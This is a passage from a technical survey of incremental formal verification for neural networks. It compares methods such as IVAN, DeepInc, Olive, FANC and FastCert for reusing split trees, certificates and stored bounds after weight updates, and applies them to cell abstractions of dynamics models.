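δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖ · η)

then the old tree proves the property for the new network exactly when it does so for the old one.

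The size of E is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. LB is the lower bound on CᵀY that the verifier obtains with the tree, and ‖C‖ is the length of the vector C. η is the greatest length that the verifier's bounds allow for the vector of values entering the last layer.

Both networks pass the same vector z into the last layer, so the update changes that layer's weighted sums by Ez, whose length is at most δη. The value of CᵀY then changes by at most ‖C‖δη. If the lower bound LB was at least zero and ‖C‖δη is at most |LB|, the lower bound stays at least zero.

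In the four-cell network from the previous section, every state in cell B has to stay at or below 2. The stored upper bound is 1.9, so LB is 0.1. Only the first ReLU is on in B, and its value is at most 2, so η is 2, while ‖C‖ is 1. The limit on δ is therefore 0.05, so the weight 0.8 can rise to 0.85. At 0.85, the state x = 2 moves to 2, so the limit is tight. For the other weight, the limit is stricter than necessary. Changing that weight from −0.5 to −0.4 exceeds the limit but has no effect in B.

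The theorem is a version of the margin test, with |LB| as the margin and ‖C‖δη as the bound on the output change. If the change is within the theorem's limit, the engineer doesn't need to recheck the leaves, because the theorem proves the property for the new network. Rechecking the tree is useful only for larger changes or for changes elsewhere in the network.

The theorem covers only changes to the last layer because its proof needs both networks to pass the same values into that layer. A change in an earlier layer alters those values, so the old η no longer applies. The change can also grow through later layers, and it can leave different units undecided, which loosens the verifier's bounds in different places. The formula doesn't account for these effects. Ugare and colleagues leave changes to earlier layers to future work, although their experiments change weights throughout the network.

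### IVAN's results on image classifiers

Ugare and colleagues rounded the weights of five image classifiers, three for small photographs and two for handwritten digits, to 16 or 8 bits. They then used the verifier to try to prove that small pixel changes would not change the predicted class. The speedups below compare total verification time with that of a fresh run.

| Network | 16 bits, reuse only | 16 bits, all of IVAN | 8 bits, reuse only | 8 bits, all of IVAN |
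|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 2.51 | 4.43 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.62 | 3.09 | 1.27 | 1.71 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.02 | 2.52 | 1.08 | 1.78 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.43 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 1.53 |
| Photographs, deeper | 1.64 | 3.21 | 1.15 | 1.25 |

The reported geometric mean speedup for the full method is 2.4x. Keeping the old tree unchanged helped much less. In half of the tests it gave a speedup of at most 15%, and in one it made verification a third slower, probably because the old tree had more leaves than the new network needed. Reordering alone was faster than reuse alone in nine of the ten tests. The record of which splits worked therefore seems more worth carrying over than the tree itself.

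The one reuse-only result above 2x does not contradict the limit derived earlier, because a fresh run on the rounded network spends time choosing splits and may choose different ones that produce a larger tree.

Most of the gain came from a few hard properties. On the fully connected digit classifier at 16 bits, 86 properties had trees of at most five nodes, and IVAN cut their total time only from 19 to 18 seconds. The total for the 12 properties with larger trees fell from 160 seconds to 23. The time for one of these fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a speedup of 43x, after pruning cut its tree from 345 nodes to 28. Cells that the verifier settled with a single bound have no splits to reuse, but savings on harder cells are useful in abstractions because a minority of cells can take nearly all of the computing time.

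To see how IVAN copes with larger updates, Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%.

| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Photographs, wider | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Photographs, deeper | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

At 5%, only the fully connected digit classifier still gained more than 10%. At 10%, four of the five networks took longer than verifying from scratch. A speedup of 0.57x means verification took about 75% longer. The old splits no longer matched the places where the new network's bounds were loose, so the verifier had to check leaves that didn't help.

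Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change disturbs a network more than rounding, pruning or fine-tuning usually does, but they didn't test fine-tuning. Random changes tend to cancel out when a unit adds up many inputs, whereas training moves weights together in a direction that reduces the error. Two updates with the same percentage change can therefore affect the output very differently.

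### Why the aircraft controllers are the closest comparison

IVAN did better on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance controllers. These have only five inputs, so the baseline verifier, RefineZono, splits the input region instead of the ReLU units. Ugare and colleagues report overall speedups of 9.5x after rounding to 16 bits and 3.1x after rounding to 8 bits. The geometric mean was 3.8x. The 16-bit figure is probably so much higher because it compares total times, which depend mostly on the hardest properties. At 16 bits, the fresh runs built trees averaging 285 nodes, and IVAN cut the total time on properties whose trees had more than five nodes from 305 seconds to 32.

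Of IVAN's experiments, this one is the closest to a cell abstraction. A dynamics model with a few state variables also has few inputs, and a grid is an input split in which each cell is a leaf of the split tree. When the verifier cuts a difficult cell into smaller pieces, it extends that tree.

But the gains are likely to be smaller on a dynamics model, for two reasons. Cells are small, whereas the ACAS Xu properties cover large parts of the input space, so the trees for cells should be smaller and reusing them should save less work. Controller properties also often hold by a wide margin, whereas a cell's margin is narrow, so its old splits are more likely to fail after an update.

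### Reusing a search that checks ReLU cases

*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepInc, a tool that rechecked old proofs after weight changes before IVAN did. DeepInc is built on Marabou, a verifier descended from Reluplex. Both verifiers describe the network as linear equations plus a rule for each ReLU, then search for values that satisfy these constraints and the negation of the property. If no such values exist, the property holds. When the search gets stuck, the verifier splits on a ReLU, so it too leaves a split tree.

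DeepInc first computes quick bounds for the new network over the whole input region. These may settle the property at once or rule out some branches of the old tree. If the property held for the old network, DeepInc then computes new bounds under each old leaf's assumptions and checks whether they still rule out a violation. It runs a full search only at the leaves where they don't.

If the old network had a counterexample, an input that violates the property, DeepInc first searches the branch where the old verifier found it. It then searches the branches that the old run never reached, starting with those whose assumptions differ least from those of the counterexample's branch. Finally, it returns to the leaves where the property held.

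Yang, Chi and colleagues used five ACAS Xu controllers, four safety properties and three robustness properties in their experiments. They changed all the weights at random by up to 0.1%, 1%, 3% or 5%, or changed only a random 10%, 30% or 50% of the weights. None of these changes altered a verdict. DeepInc was faster than Marabou in 81% of cases, and Marabou took about twice as long in total.

The average combines two very different speedups. DeepInc was 61% faster when the property held and 4,101% faster, or about 42 times as fast, when there was a counterexample. For rechecking an abstraction, the 61% figure is more relevant if most of the stored transitions still hold after the update.

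With DeepInc, between 86% and 89% of the old proved leaves passed without a full search, and the share was no lower for 5% changes than for 1% changes. This is more encouraging for large updates than IVAN's results at 5%, but the two aren't directly comparable. DeepInc's figure is a share of leaves, not of time, and the remaining leaves, roughly one in eight, may have taken much of the running time. The networks also differ, and small controllers may tolerate random changes better than image classifiers do.

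Yang, Chi and colleagues also used DeepInc while repairing controllers that violated a safety property. They retrained each controller by gradient descent but capped each weight's change at 1%, 3% or 5%. This preserved more of the other properties than existing repair methods did, although the smallest cap often made the violation hard to fix. An engineer retraining a dynamics model could use a similar cap to keep the old splits useful, but the model might then fit the new data less well.

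### Looking for broken transitions first

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies DeepInc's lesson about counterexamples to IVAN's kind of tree. Its tool, Olive, also starts from the old leaves but visits them in order of how likely they are to contain a counterexample. It rates a leaf as more likely to contain one if the leaf is deep in the tree, where the bounds are more accurate, or if its old lower bound was small, which means the property only just held.

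One version of Olive always picks the deepest leaf and uses the bound to break ties. The other sometimes tries lower-ranked leaves, in case the update has made the old ranking misleading. In a small example on the tool's website, under *Network and specification*, the first version finds a counterexample in the first leaf it tries, while IVAN takes three attempts.

Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 problems, using 15 altered versions of five image classifiers, some pruned and others rounded to 8 bits. They sized each input region so that the old tree usually had between 100 and 500 nodes, which excluded easy problems where reuse gains little. On these problems IVAN, which a different group developed, was still 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as plain branch and bound.

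Olive was usually faster than IVAN. On a digit classifier with 12% of its weights pruned, Olive's speedup was about 35x, compared with 2.3x for IVAN. But nearly all of the extra speed came from problems with counterexamples. When the property held, the two took about the same time, because both had to check every leaf.

In an abstraction, a counterexample is a state in cell q that the new network sends outside S(q). A search like Olive's could therefore quickly find the cells that need new transitions after an update. The engineer would still need a new reachable set for each of these cells to know which transitions to add. For cells whose old transitions still cover the new network's behavior, Olive offers no advantage over IVAN.

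Zhang and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN from scratch, and it was at most 2.3 times as fast as plain branch and bound. But they used a machine with 60 virtual processors, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from processing many cases at once on a GPU, so the comparison probably understates how fast a run from scratch can be. Verifiers that start from scratch also keep improving in other ways. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), for example, improves the search order.

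A GPU would also change how much time reuse saves. If it can bound a whole level of the tree at once, a fresh run over a balanced tree with 143 leaves takes about nine rounds, while a run that starts from the leaves takes one. For trees too large to process this way, the saving falls toward a factor of two. IVAN, DeepInc and Olive ran on CPUs, so their results don't show how large the saving would be on a GPU.

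POSTECH's *Utilization of Activation Property for Efficient Incremental Neural Network Verification* also targets similar networks, and criticizes existing methods of reusing branch and bound for ignoring much of the information from the old run. Methods that verify a network during operation, as its weights or inputs shift, also keep and adjust old branches.

### Learned conflicts apply only to the old network

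A split tree is only a plan for a proof, so it can't make the new proof wrong. Some verifiers also save facts they proved about the old network, and those can be false for the new one.

Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) added this kind of memory to Marabou in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. When the verifier proves that a case can't contain a violation, it stores the combination of ReLU states that defines the case, such as "unit 3 on and unit 8 off", as a learned conflict. In later runs, a separate logic solver checks each new case against the stored conflicts. It either rules the case out immediately or determines that some other unit must be on or off.

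The proof that reusing old case splits is sound requires both runs to use the same network. The later run must also cover an input region no larger than the earlier one and check for violations in an output region no larger than before. The proof doesn't cover a network whose weights have changed, even slightly.

Suppose, for example, that unit 1 is on when x is at least 1, and unit 2 is on when x is at least 1.05. No state can have unit 1 off and unit 2 on, so the verifier records that combination as a conflict. An update then lowers unit 2's threshold to 0.95. States with x between 0.95 and 1 now have this combination, but a verifier that reuses the old conflict will skip them. If one of these states leads to an unsafe cell, the verifier will wrongly report that the model is safe.

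The engineer can still use an old conflict as a guess and have the verifier try to prove it again for the new network. But a conflict recorded at a leaf lists the splits that lead to that leaf, so proving it again means recomputing the leaf's bounds. Rechecking the conflicts one by one is therefore much like rechecking the old tree. A verifier could avoid this only by proving each conflict for a whole range of weights from the start.

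Learned conflicts are more useful while the network stays fixed. Elsaleh and colleagues measured a 1.35x speedup from reusing them to find how far an image could change before a digit classifier changed its answer. The speedup was 1.92x on 491 problems from a spacecraft docking system, where the verifier halved difficult input regions and passed the conflicts down to each half. The docking network was retrained between rounds, but the verifier passed conflicts only from a region to its pieces, not from one version of the network to the next.

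An engineer refining a grid can reuse conflicts the way the verifier does in the docking test. When the engineer splits a cell in two, the conflicts learned on the original cell still apply to both parts, as long as the verifier checks the same successor set or a larger one. Learned conflicts can therefore make each abstraction faster to build, including the one built after retraining, but they don't carry over from one network to the next.

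### Rechecking a Farkas certificate

Some verifiers can save a more detailed proof for each leaf. Once the splits have fixed the important ReLU units and linear bounds have replaced any still undecided, the verifier checks whether the resulting linear equations and inequalities have a solution. If they have none, some set of multipliers makes the constraints add up to a false statement, such as 0 ≥ 1. This list of multipliers is called a Farkas certificate. Anyone can check it with simple arithmetic, without repeating the search that found it.

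Unlike a learned conflict, a certificate is something the verifier can try directly on the new network. The argument is valid even if the multipliers aren't the best ones, because adding up true constraints always gives another true constraint. After an update, the variables may no longer cancel completely, but the verifier can bound the remaining terms.

For example, both units are on in cell B of the first toy network, so a = x and b = x − 1, and the next state is y = 0.5 + a − b. Adding the three equations with suitable signs cancels a, b and x and leaves y = 1.5. This contradicts the requirement that y be above 2 in the unsafe cell, so B can't reach it.

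Suppose an update changes the weight on the second unit from −1 to −0.9. The same addition now gives y = 1.5 + 0.1b. Since b lies between 0 and 1 in B, y is at most 1.6, and the old certificate still proves that B is safe. If the weight had changed to −0.4, the addition would give y = 1.5 + 0.6b, which can reach 2.1. The certificate would then fail, and the new network would in fact send x = 2 into the unsafe cell.

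The verifier has to use the new network to recompute the range of every leftover variable, such as b in the example. It also has to recompute the linear limits for undecided units, because these depend on the range of each unit's input. If it skips either step, it could accept a false proof. Once both are recomputed, the check takes one pass over the constraints, while finding a new certificate requires solving a linear program.

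DeepInc comes close to testing this idea. At each proved leaf, the old search ended with one combined equation whose two sides could not be equal within the variables' bounds. DeepInc's original design rebuilds that equation from the new weights, eliminating the same variables as before, and checks whether the contradiction remains. But Yang, Chi and colleagues found that rebuilding it usually didn't help, so in the experiments they skipped that step and only computed tighter bounds under the old leaf's assumptions. The 86% to 89% of leaves that passed therefore support reusing splits but don't show that old certificates survive.

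In a related attempt, Ugare and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, the old solution as a starting point for verifying the updated network and saw no significant speedup. They reused a solution rather than a certificate, so rechecking the multipliers could still help. But if fresh bounds at the old leaves already settle most cases, certificates can save time only at the leaves where computing those bounds is slow.

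### Which splits survive training from new initial weights

If the new network was trained from new initial weights, its units no longer behave like the corresponding units in the old network, so the old tree of ReLU splits may divide the cell in useless places. For example, if a unit is active throughout the cell in the new network, one side of its split is empty and the other is the original problem.

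Rechecking such a tree is still sound, because the leaves cover every state, but it can be much slower than starting over. If none of the old splits helps, the verifier may have to check dozens of leaves that are each about as hard as the whole cell. IVAN's losses at 10% random change are a mild example. The observed scores don't help either, because they rank units whose functions have changed.

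Cuts in the state space keep their meaning for any network, including one with a different number of layers or units. But the new network may not need them, even if it makes exactly the same predictions. For states at or above zero, the first toy network computes the same function as

f(x) = 1.5 − ReLU(1 − x)

The original network needed a cut in cell B because interval arithmetic doesn't account for the cancellation between the network's two units. In the new network, the only unit is off throughout B, so interval arithmetic gives exactly 1.5 without a cut. Rechecking the two old halves of B would take two bound computations when one is enough.

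A verifier can limit this waste by bounding the whole cell before it checks the old leaves, as DeepInc does. This adds one quick computation per cell and avoids the old splits wherever the new network doesn't need them. Engineers who expect to retrain from new initial weights can also have the verifier split on the state instead of on ReLU units when they build the first abstraction. This is practical for models with a few state variables, but with many, splitting the state space produces too many pieces. Verifiers then split on ReLU units instead, and those splits lose their value after retraining.

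## Reusing intermediate sets through containment checks

With a split tree, the verifier can reuse the old splits but must still compute every bound from the new network. Stored sets of inner-layer values let it reuse part of the old proof as well. When a verifier bounds a network over a cell, it often works through the layers in order and computes a set of possible values at each one. If the engineer saves these sets, the verifier can later check whether the new network still maps each set into the next. If it does, the old conclusion also holds for the new network.

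### One check per layer

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, set out the conditions. Write g′ᵢ for layer i of the new network, n for the number of layers and Zᵢ for the stored set at layer i. For a cell q with successor set S(q), the old transitions hold if

g′₁(q) ⊆ Z₁

g′ᵢ₊₁(Zᵢ) ⊆ Zᵢ₊₁ for i = 1 to n − 2

g′ₙ(Zₙ₋₁) ⊆ S(q)

Any state in q enters Z₁ after the first layer, then Z₂, and so on until the last layer puts it in S(q). Each check involves only one layer and doesn't need the result of any other, so separate machines can run them all at once. With enough machines, the recheck takes as long as the slowest layer's check.

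Stored sets may leave no room for the network to change. For a single layer, interval arithmetic gives the smallest box that holds all the outputs. If the old verifier computed each box from the previous one this way, an update that raises any upper limit even slightly will make a containment check fail. With bounds from CROWN, the checks may fail even for the old network, because CROWN traces each bound back to the input and its box at one layer may be smaller than the previous box alone would justify. The engineer should therefore test the saved sets on the old network first.

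To tolerate more change, Cheng and Yan keep only some of the sets and check several layers at once with a more exact method. In a six-layer network, keeping Z₂ and Z₄ leaves three checks of two layers each. Interval arithmetic loses accuracy over two layers, so the stored set is usually larger than necessary, and an exact solver can show that the new values still fit inside it. In one of their examples, a unit has a stored upper limit of 12. After the input range is widened, interval arithmetic puts the unit's maximum at 12.4, but the exact maximum is only 6.2, so the old set still works. The same slack would also help when the weights change.

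The engineer can also widen the stored sets in advance. In the earlier four-cell network, f(x) = 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.3, the first unit outputs between 1 and 2 from cell B, the second outputs 0, and the next state has to stay between 1 and 2. Suppose the engineer widens the stored set to between 0.95 and 2.1 for the first unit and between 0 and 0.1 for the second. The output layer maps this larger set to values between 1.01 and 1.98, so the proof still holds. If an update then multiplies the first unit's input by 1.05, the unit outputs between 1.05 and 2.1, which is inside the widened set. The cell passes without new analysis of the output layer, whereas the layer-by-layer bound on the output change rejected B after the same update.

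But widening the set leaves less margin for changes to the output layer. If the update instead raises the 0.8 weight to 0.82, the output layer maps the widened set as far as 2.02, which is outside B, but would have mapped the original set only as far as 1.94. The engineer has to divide each cell's margin among all the network's layers, and so has to guess which layers will change most.

### When a layer fails

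If only one layer fails, Cheng and Yan try to repair the chain. Suppose the new layer i + 1 sends part of Zᵢ outside Zᵢ₊₁. The verifier replaces Zᵢ₊₁ with a larger set that contains the new values and propagates it through the later layers one at a time. If the result fits inside the stored set at one of those layers, the old proof applies from there.

If it never fits, the verifier has to check whether the new network can actually produce the extra values, which is an ordinary verification problem on part of the network. In the worst case, the first layer fails, nothing is reusable, and the verifier may have to start over. This repair assumes that every other layer passes, but ordinary fine-tuning changes all the layers, so several could easily fail together.

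Cheng and Yan also suggest storing a simpler network whose outputs include all of the old network's outputs. If they also include all of the new network's outputs, anything the engineer proved about the simpler network holds for the new one. Their experiment tested only the stored sets.

### Four fine-tunings of a model car

The experiment used a 1/10-scale vehicle that followed a track by camera. Its network took a 224-by-224-pixel image and produced one number between 0 and 1 for the horizontal position of the next waypoint. Cheng and Yan fine-tuned the network four times, each time starting from the latest version. For the recheck, they divided the verified layers into two parts and tested both against the stored sets.

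The four rechecks took 37.5%, 4.2%, 4.7% and 8.5% of the original verification time, and the safety property held each time. The first saving was smaller because the original proof had been quick. The 0.16% figure in Cheng and Yan's introduction is for a wider input range with no change in weights.

These percentages count only the slower of the two parts, since both can run at once. The total computation could be up to twice as large, reaching 75% for the first update and about 8% to 17% for the other three. The saving for those three would still be large.

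Cheng and Yan verified only the layers after the convolutions, because verifiers at the time could not handle the whole network. They froze the convolution layers during fine-tuning, so every version passed the same values into the verified layers. They set the input region by recording the lowest and highest value of each unit entering those layers over the whole dataset, then adding a buffer. The proof therefore covers only images whose values stay within those ranges, and the car needs a monitor to detect any others. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same combination of a proof that starts at an inner layer and a monitor that checks the proof's assumption during operation.

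A dynamics model with a few state variables doesn't need this workaround, because the verifier can start from the cell itself. In that respect, the later layers of the car's network are reasonably similar to a small dynamics model. But the study covers only four small updates and one output, and the property it checked may have held by a much wider margin than a cell's transitions would.

### Sharing one stored set among many queries

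Each stored set described so far belongs to one cell. A template can save more work if many proofs share it. *Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates for an unchanged image classifier that has to pass hundreds of similar tests on one image, such as checking whether altering any small patch could change the predicted class.

To build a template, the verifier looks for the largest change to the pixels that it can prove harmless. It takes the resulting box of values at layer k and enlarges it as long as it can still prove the property from there. For each later query, it computes bounds only up to layer k. If they fit inside the template, the property holds and the verifier skips the remaining layers. Checking whether one box contains another takes two comparisons per unit. Using templates made verification of fully connected networks 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast.

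*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) extended the idea to networks whose weights have changed. Its tool, FANC, makes several templates for each image on the old network, so that some are likely to remain usable after the update. It then runs the original image through the first k layers of the new network in a single forward pass and widens each template to include a small box around the result.

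FANC next tries to prove each widened template again through the new network's later layers and discards any that fail. It then uses the remaining templates to answer queries, and finishes the usual analysis for any query that doesn't fit inside one. Elsaleh and colleagues describe this kind of transfer as heuristic. The widening is a guess, but it can't lead to a false proof because FANC only uses templates it has proved again for the new network.

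How much the verifier has to prove again depends on which layers changed. If the layers after layer k are unchanged, the old templates remain valid, and the verifier needs only new bounds up to layer k. If the later layers changed, it has to prove every template again. If only those layers changed, it can instead skip the templates and recompute from the last unchanged layer.

Ugare and colleagues tested FANC on four image classifiers with rounded weights. The table shows how many templates remained valid and how much faster FANC was than verifying from scratch in the patch tests.

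| Network | Templates still valid, 16 bits | Templates still valid, 8 bits | Speedup, 16 bits | Speedup, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 75% | 78% | 2.25 | 2.63 |
| Digits, convolutional | 84% | 85% | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| Photographs, fully connected | 54% | 28% | 1.64 | 1.13 |
| Photographs, convolutional | 48% | 47% | 1.41 | 1.28 |

Over all the rounding tests, the median speedup was 1.55x and the highest was 4.1x. Without widening, the overall speedup fell from 1.5x to 1.26x. These figures exclude template creation time. When the total includes that time and the verification of both the old network and one new version, the speedup ranged from 0.99x to 2.35x. An engineer who updates a model many times can spread the creation time over more versions.

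With pruning, the median speedup was 1.48x, but it could disappear suddenly as more weights were removed. On the fully connected digit classifier, FANC was 2.8 times as fast as a fresh run with 60% of the weights removed, 1.09 times as fast with 70% removed, and slightly slower with 80% removed. Ugare and colleagues measured how far apart the networks were as the largest relative difference between their values at any layer over a set of sample images. It was 0.10 at 60% pruning and 0.16 at 70%.

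An engineer could compute this difference on sample states, using only ordinary forward passes, before deciding whether to try templates. The right cutoff depends on the network, though. The convolutional digit classifier still had a speedup of 1.36x at a difference of 0.27.

FANC gave no overall speedup when every pixel could vary by a small amount, because there were too few queries for each template. This result is discouraging for grids, since a grid cell is also a box around a single point.

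### Why templates fail to match

A template must be wide enough to cover many queries but narrow enough for the verifier to prove the property from it. Das, Ugare and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026), using fixed networks and so avoiding the added difficulty of matching after the weights change.

Their explanation starts with undecided ReLU units, whose inputs may be positive or negative within the box. If a query's box Q fits inside a template T, every unit that is undecided in Q is also undecided in T, because T allows a wider range:

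Q ⊆ T implies Undecided(Q) ⊆ Undecided(T)

A template that covers many queries must therefore include every unit that is undecided in any of them. Each undecided unit loosens the verifier's bounds, and with too many the proof fails.

Das and colleagues measure this with what they call jointly stable neurons, the share of a layer's units that are decided in at least a fraction p of the queries. Suppose a layer has 200 units and each of ten queries leaves 20 undecided. If they are the same 20 every time, 90% of the units are decided in all ten queries, and one template may cover them all. If each query leaves a different 20 undecided, no unit is decided in all ten, so a template covering all the queries would have 200 undecided units and would probably be useless.

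Tests of the measure used digit and photograph classifiers with seven layers of 200 units, trained with six different methods. Templates rarely matched at the first layer and matched more often at later ones. Match rates were generally higher for networks trained with certified bounds than for those with standard training or PGD, which trains on images altered to fool the network. Match rates also varied among the certified methods. At the second layer of the digit classifiers, about 80% of queries matched with TAPS and under 60% with CPD.

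More jointly stable units usually meant more matches. But in the photograph classifiers with standard or PGD training, few queries matched even though many early units were jointly stable, because the units' ranges differed too much from one query to the next.

Because match rates vary so much, Das and colleagues built FastCert, which tries templates on 200 sample queries per image before the main run. It then uses templates only at layers where enough queries match to save time, and turns them off if no layer qualifies. The next table gives its results for one set of tests, with 750,000 queries per network. Speedups are relative to verification without templates, and CURE is another certified training method.

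| Training | Digits, queries matched | Digits, speedup | Photographs, queries matched | Photographs, speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.2% | 1.34 | 0% | 0.99 |
| PGD | 88.7% | 1.17 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
| CURE | 85.3% | 1.24 | 31.5% | 1.02 |
| CPD, larger network | 98.6% | 2.10 | 68.4% | 1.45 |

FastCert was 1.13 times as fast on average as earlier template reuse, which always tried one template at layers 2 and 3. It was faster in 46 of 48 comparisons. Part of its advantage came from stopping template checks when they weren't helping. The earlier method kept trying them, which slowed verification by up to 14% on networks where few queries matched.

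Engineers usually train dynamics models only to reduce prediction error, as in the first row of the table. In that row, nearly every query matched on digits and none matched on photographs, so neither result is a reliable estimate of the match rate for a network that predicts physical states.

### Calculating the speedup

Das and colleagues also give a formula for when templates save time. It assumes that bounding any layer takes the same time ν. Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the templates, and ρ the share of queries that match. Then

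speedup = 1 / (1 + h − ρ(L − k)/L)

The overhead h is the time spent making and checking templates, as a fraction of the time a run without templates would take:

h = λm/r + ηm/(Lν)

Here m is the number of templates, r the number of queries, λ the number of full verifier runs needed to make one template, and η the time to compare a query with one template.

In a network with 7 layers, templates at layer 2 and an overhead of 0.1, each match skips five layers. With a match rate of 0.6, the speedup is 1 / (1.1 − 0.43), or about 1.49x. With a match rate of 0.1, it is 1 / (1.1 − 0.07), or about 0.97x, so the templates slow verification down. They save time only when the match rate is above 0.14.

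Templates at later layers match more often but save less computation. At layer 5, each match skips only two layers, so even a match rate of 0.9 gives a speedup of just 1.19x. This is probably why FastCert gained so little on the digit classifier with PGD training, although almost 89% of its queries matched. Dynamics models like those of Adams and colleagues have only a few hidden layers, so few remain to skip once templates begin to match.

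### Applying the formula to a grid

None of these experiments used a grid of cells, but the formula suggests that a grid's many queries would help spread out the computation needed to make templates. With 10,000 cells, four templates that each take ten verifier runs would add only 0.004 to the overhead.

But four templates probably won't be enough, because distant cells are unlikely to share one. They contain different states, so the inner values usually differ too. They also have different successor sets, and a template that can be used to prove that the next state lies in one cell's successor set may not help with another's. Das and colleagues tested only groups of queries that came from the same image and had the same property, and they leave sharing between different inputs to future work.

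If each template covers 100 neighboring cells, the grid needs 100 templates, and making them adds 0.1 to the overhead, as in the worked example. If each covers only ten, the grid needs 1,000 templates and the overhead rises to 1, so templates can't save time even if every cell matches. Using one property for all cells, such as "the next state is not unsafe", could make sharing easier, but it wouldn't establish the transitions that the graph needs.

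If an update changes the later layers, the verifier has to prove the existing templates again. Proving a template takes one pass through the L − k later layers, and each matching cell saves one such pass. Templates therefore save work only if more cells match than there are templates, ignoring the time for comparisons. If every cell has its own template, proving them again takes as much work as the matches save, but the engineer may still get the answer sooner by running the two halves of each proof on separate machines.

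This calculation assumes one quick pass per cell. A verifier that splits hard problems into many cases can gain more, because two short pieces of a network may need far fewer splits than the whole network. That may be why three of the four rechecks on the model car took at most 17% of the original computation, counting both parts.

Hard cells would benefit most from such savings, but simple boxes often can't store their proofs. The first section's toy network needed a cut in cell B, but the smallest box that covers the unit outputs from both halves is the same one that interval arithmetic gives without the cut, so the output can again reach the unsafe cell. The verifier must either store a separate box for every leaf of the split tree or store a relation between units, like the first section's template, which limits the difference between their outputs. A relation can cover both halves at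 once, but checking it on the new network takes more than comparing interval endpoints.

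## Proving transitions for a range of weights in advance

Split trees, certificates and stored sets help only after an update, when the verifier has to compute something about the new network. The engineer can instead prove each cell's transitions beforehand for every network whose weights lie within chosen ranges. After an update, a program then only has to check that every weight is still within its range.

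This method suits models that keep learning while in use, because checking that the new weights are in range takes far less time than even one quick pass over the grid. The proof also covers any number of updates, since only the latest weights need to be in range. Because the engineer knows the limits before training starts, the training program can keep the weights within them. The method doesn't help when engineers retrain from new initial weights, because the resulting weights will almost certainly be out of range.

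### Bounding an interval network

An interval network has a range in place of each weight, and interval arithmetic can bound its output almost as quickly as it bounds an ordinary network's. In the earlier four-cell example, the network is f(x) = 0.8 ReLU(x) − 0.5 ReLU(x − 2) + 0.3, the system starts in cell A, and cell D is unsafe. Suppose each of the network's seven weights and biases may move by up to r from its current value.

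With r = 0.01, the first unit's input weight lies between 0.99 and 1.01 and its bias between −0.01 and 0.01. In cell B, where x is between 1 and 2, the unit's smallest value is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 = 0.98 and its largest is 1.01 × 2 + 0.01 = 2.03. Its outgoing weight lies between 0.79 and 0.81, so it adds between 0.774 and 1.644 to the output. The second unit subtracts at most 0.015, and the output bias adds between 0.29 and 0.31. Every network in the range therefore maps every point in B to a value between 1.05 and 1.95, so B still leads only to itself.

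| r | Bounds from B | Successors of B | Bounds from C | Successors of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.05 to 1.95 | B | 1.32 to 2.77 | B, C |
| 0.02 | 0.998 to 2.009 | A, B, C | 1.23 to 2.85 | B, C |
| 0.04 | 0.89 to 2.12 | A, B, C | 1.06 to 2.994 | B, C |
| 0.05 | 0.84 to 2.18 | A, B, C | 0.98 to 3.07 | A, B, C, D |

B keeps its stored successor set only for r up to just over 0.018, much less than the 0.05 by which the 0.8 weight could rise if it changed alone.

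Wider ranges add transitions for two reasons. At r = 0.02, some networks in the range send part of B into C, although the current network doesn't. Interval arithmetic also adds a transition from B to A, which no network in the range has, because it allows the two units to have different values of x.

The extra transitions do not break the safety proof until r reaches 0.05, when C gains a transition to D. This transition is spurious too, since the highest next state any network in the range can produce from C is 2.71. Splitting C at 2.5 lowers the upper bound on the next state to 2.92 and restores the proof.

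The engineer therefore doesn't have to keep every stored transition. They can build the graph from the interval network's reachable sets, check that no path leads to an unsafe cell, and widen the range until one does. Here the safety verdict still holds at r = 0.04 without any cuts, more than twice the range that keeps B's transitions unchanged.

In larger networks the bounds widen much faster. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, write every range as a center plus or minus a radius. If a layer has weights W ± R and receives values z ± s, then the radius of its weighted sums is

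|W|s + R|z| + Rs

plus the radius of the bias. The first term is the uncertainty inherited from earlier layers, and the other two come from this layer's own weights. In a layer with 100 inputs of about 1 each, letting every weight move by only 0.0025 makes the second term 0.25. The next layer then multiplies this by the absolute values of its own weights. The layer-by-layer bound on the output change grows in the same way, but that bound uses the actual update, while the interval network has to allow for the worst one in the range.

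Researchers have also used this arithmetic to certify networks against other changes in the weights. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues list the random weights of Bayesian networks, poisoned training data, and rounding. Their own method bounds the output at individual data points, but an abstraction needs bounds over whole cells. The input is then a range too, which makes the bounds looser from the first layer on.

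### A motion-prediction network updated at every step

*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) includes the experiment closest to a dynamics model that is still learning. The network in that experiment predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. Each velocity has three components, so the network has nine inputs and nine outputs, and it has 4 layers with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

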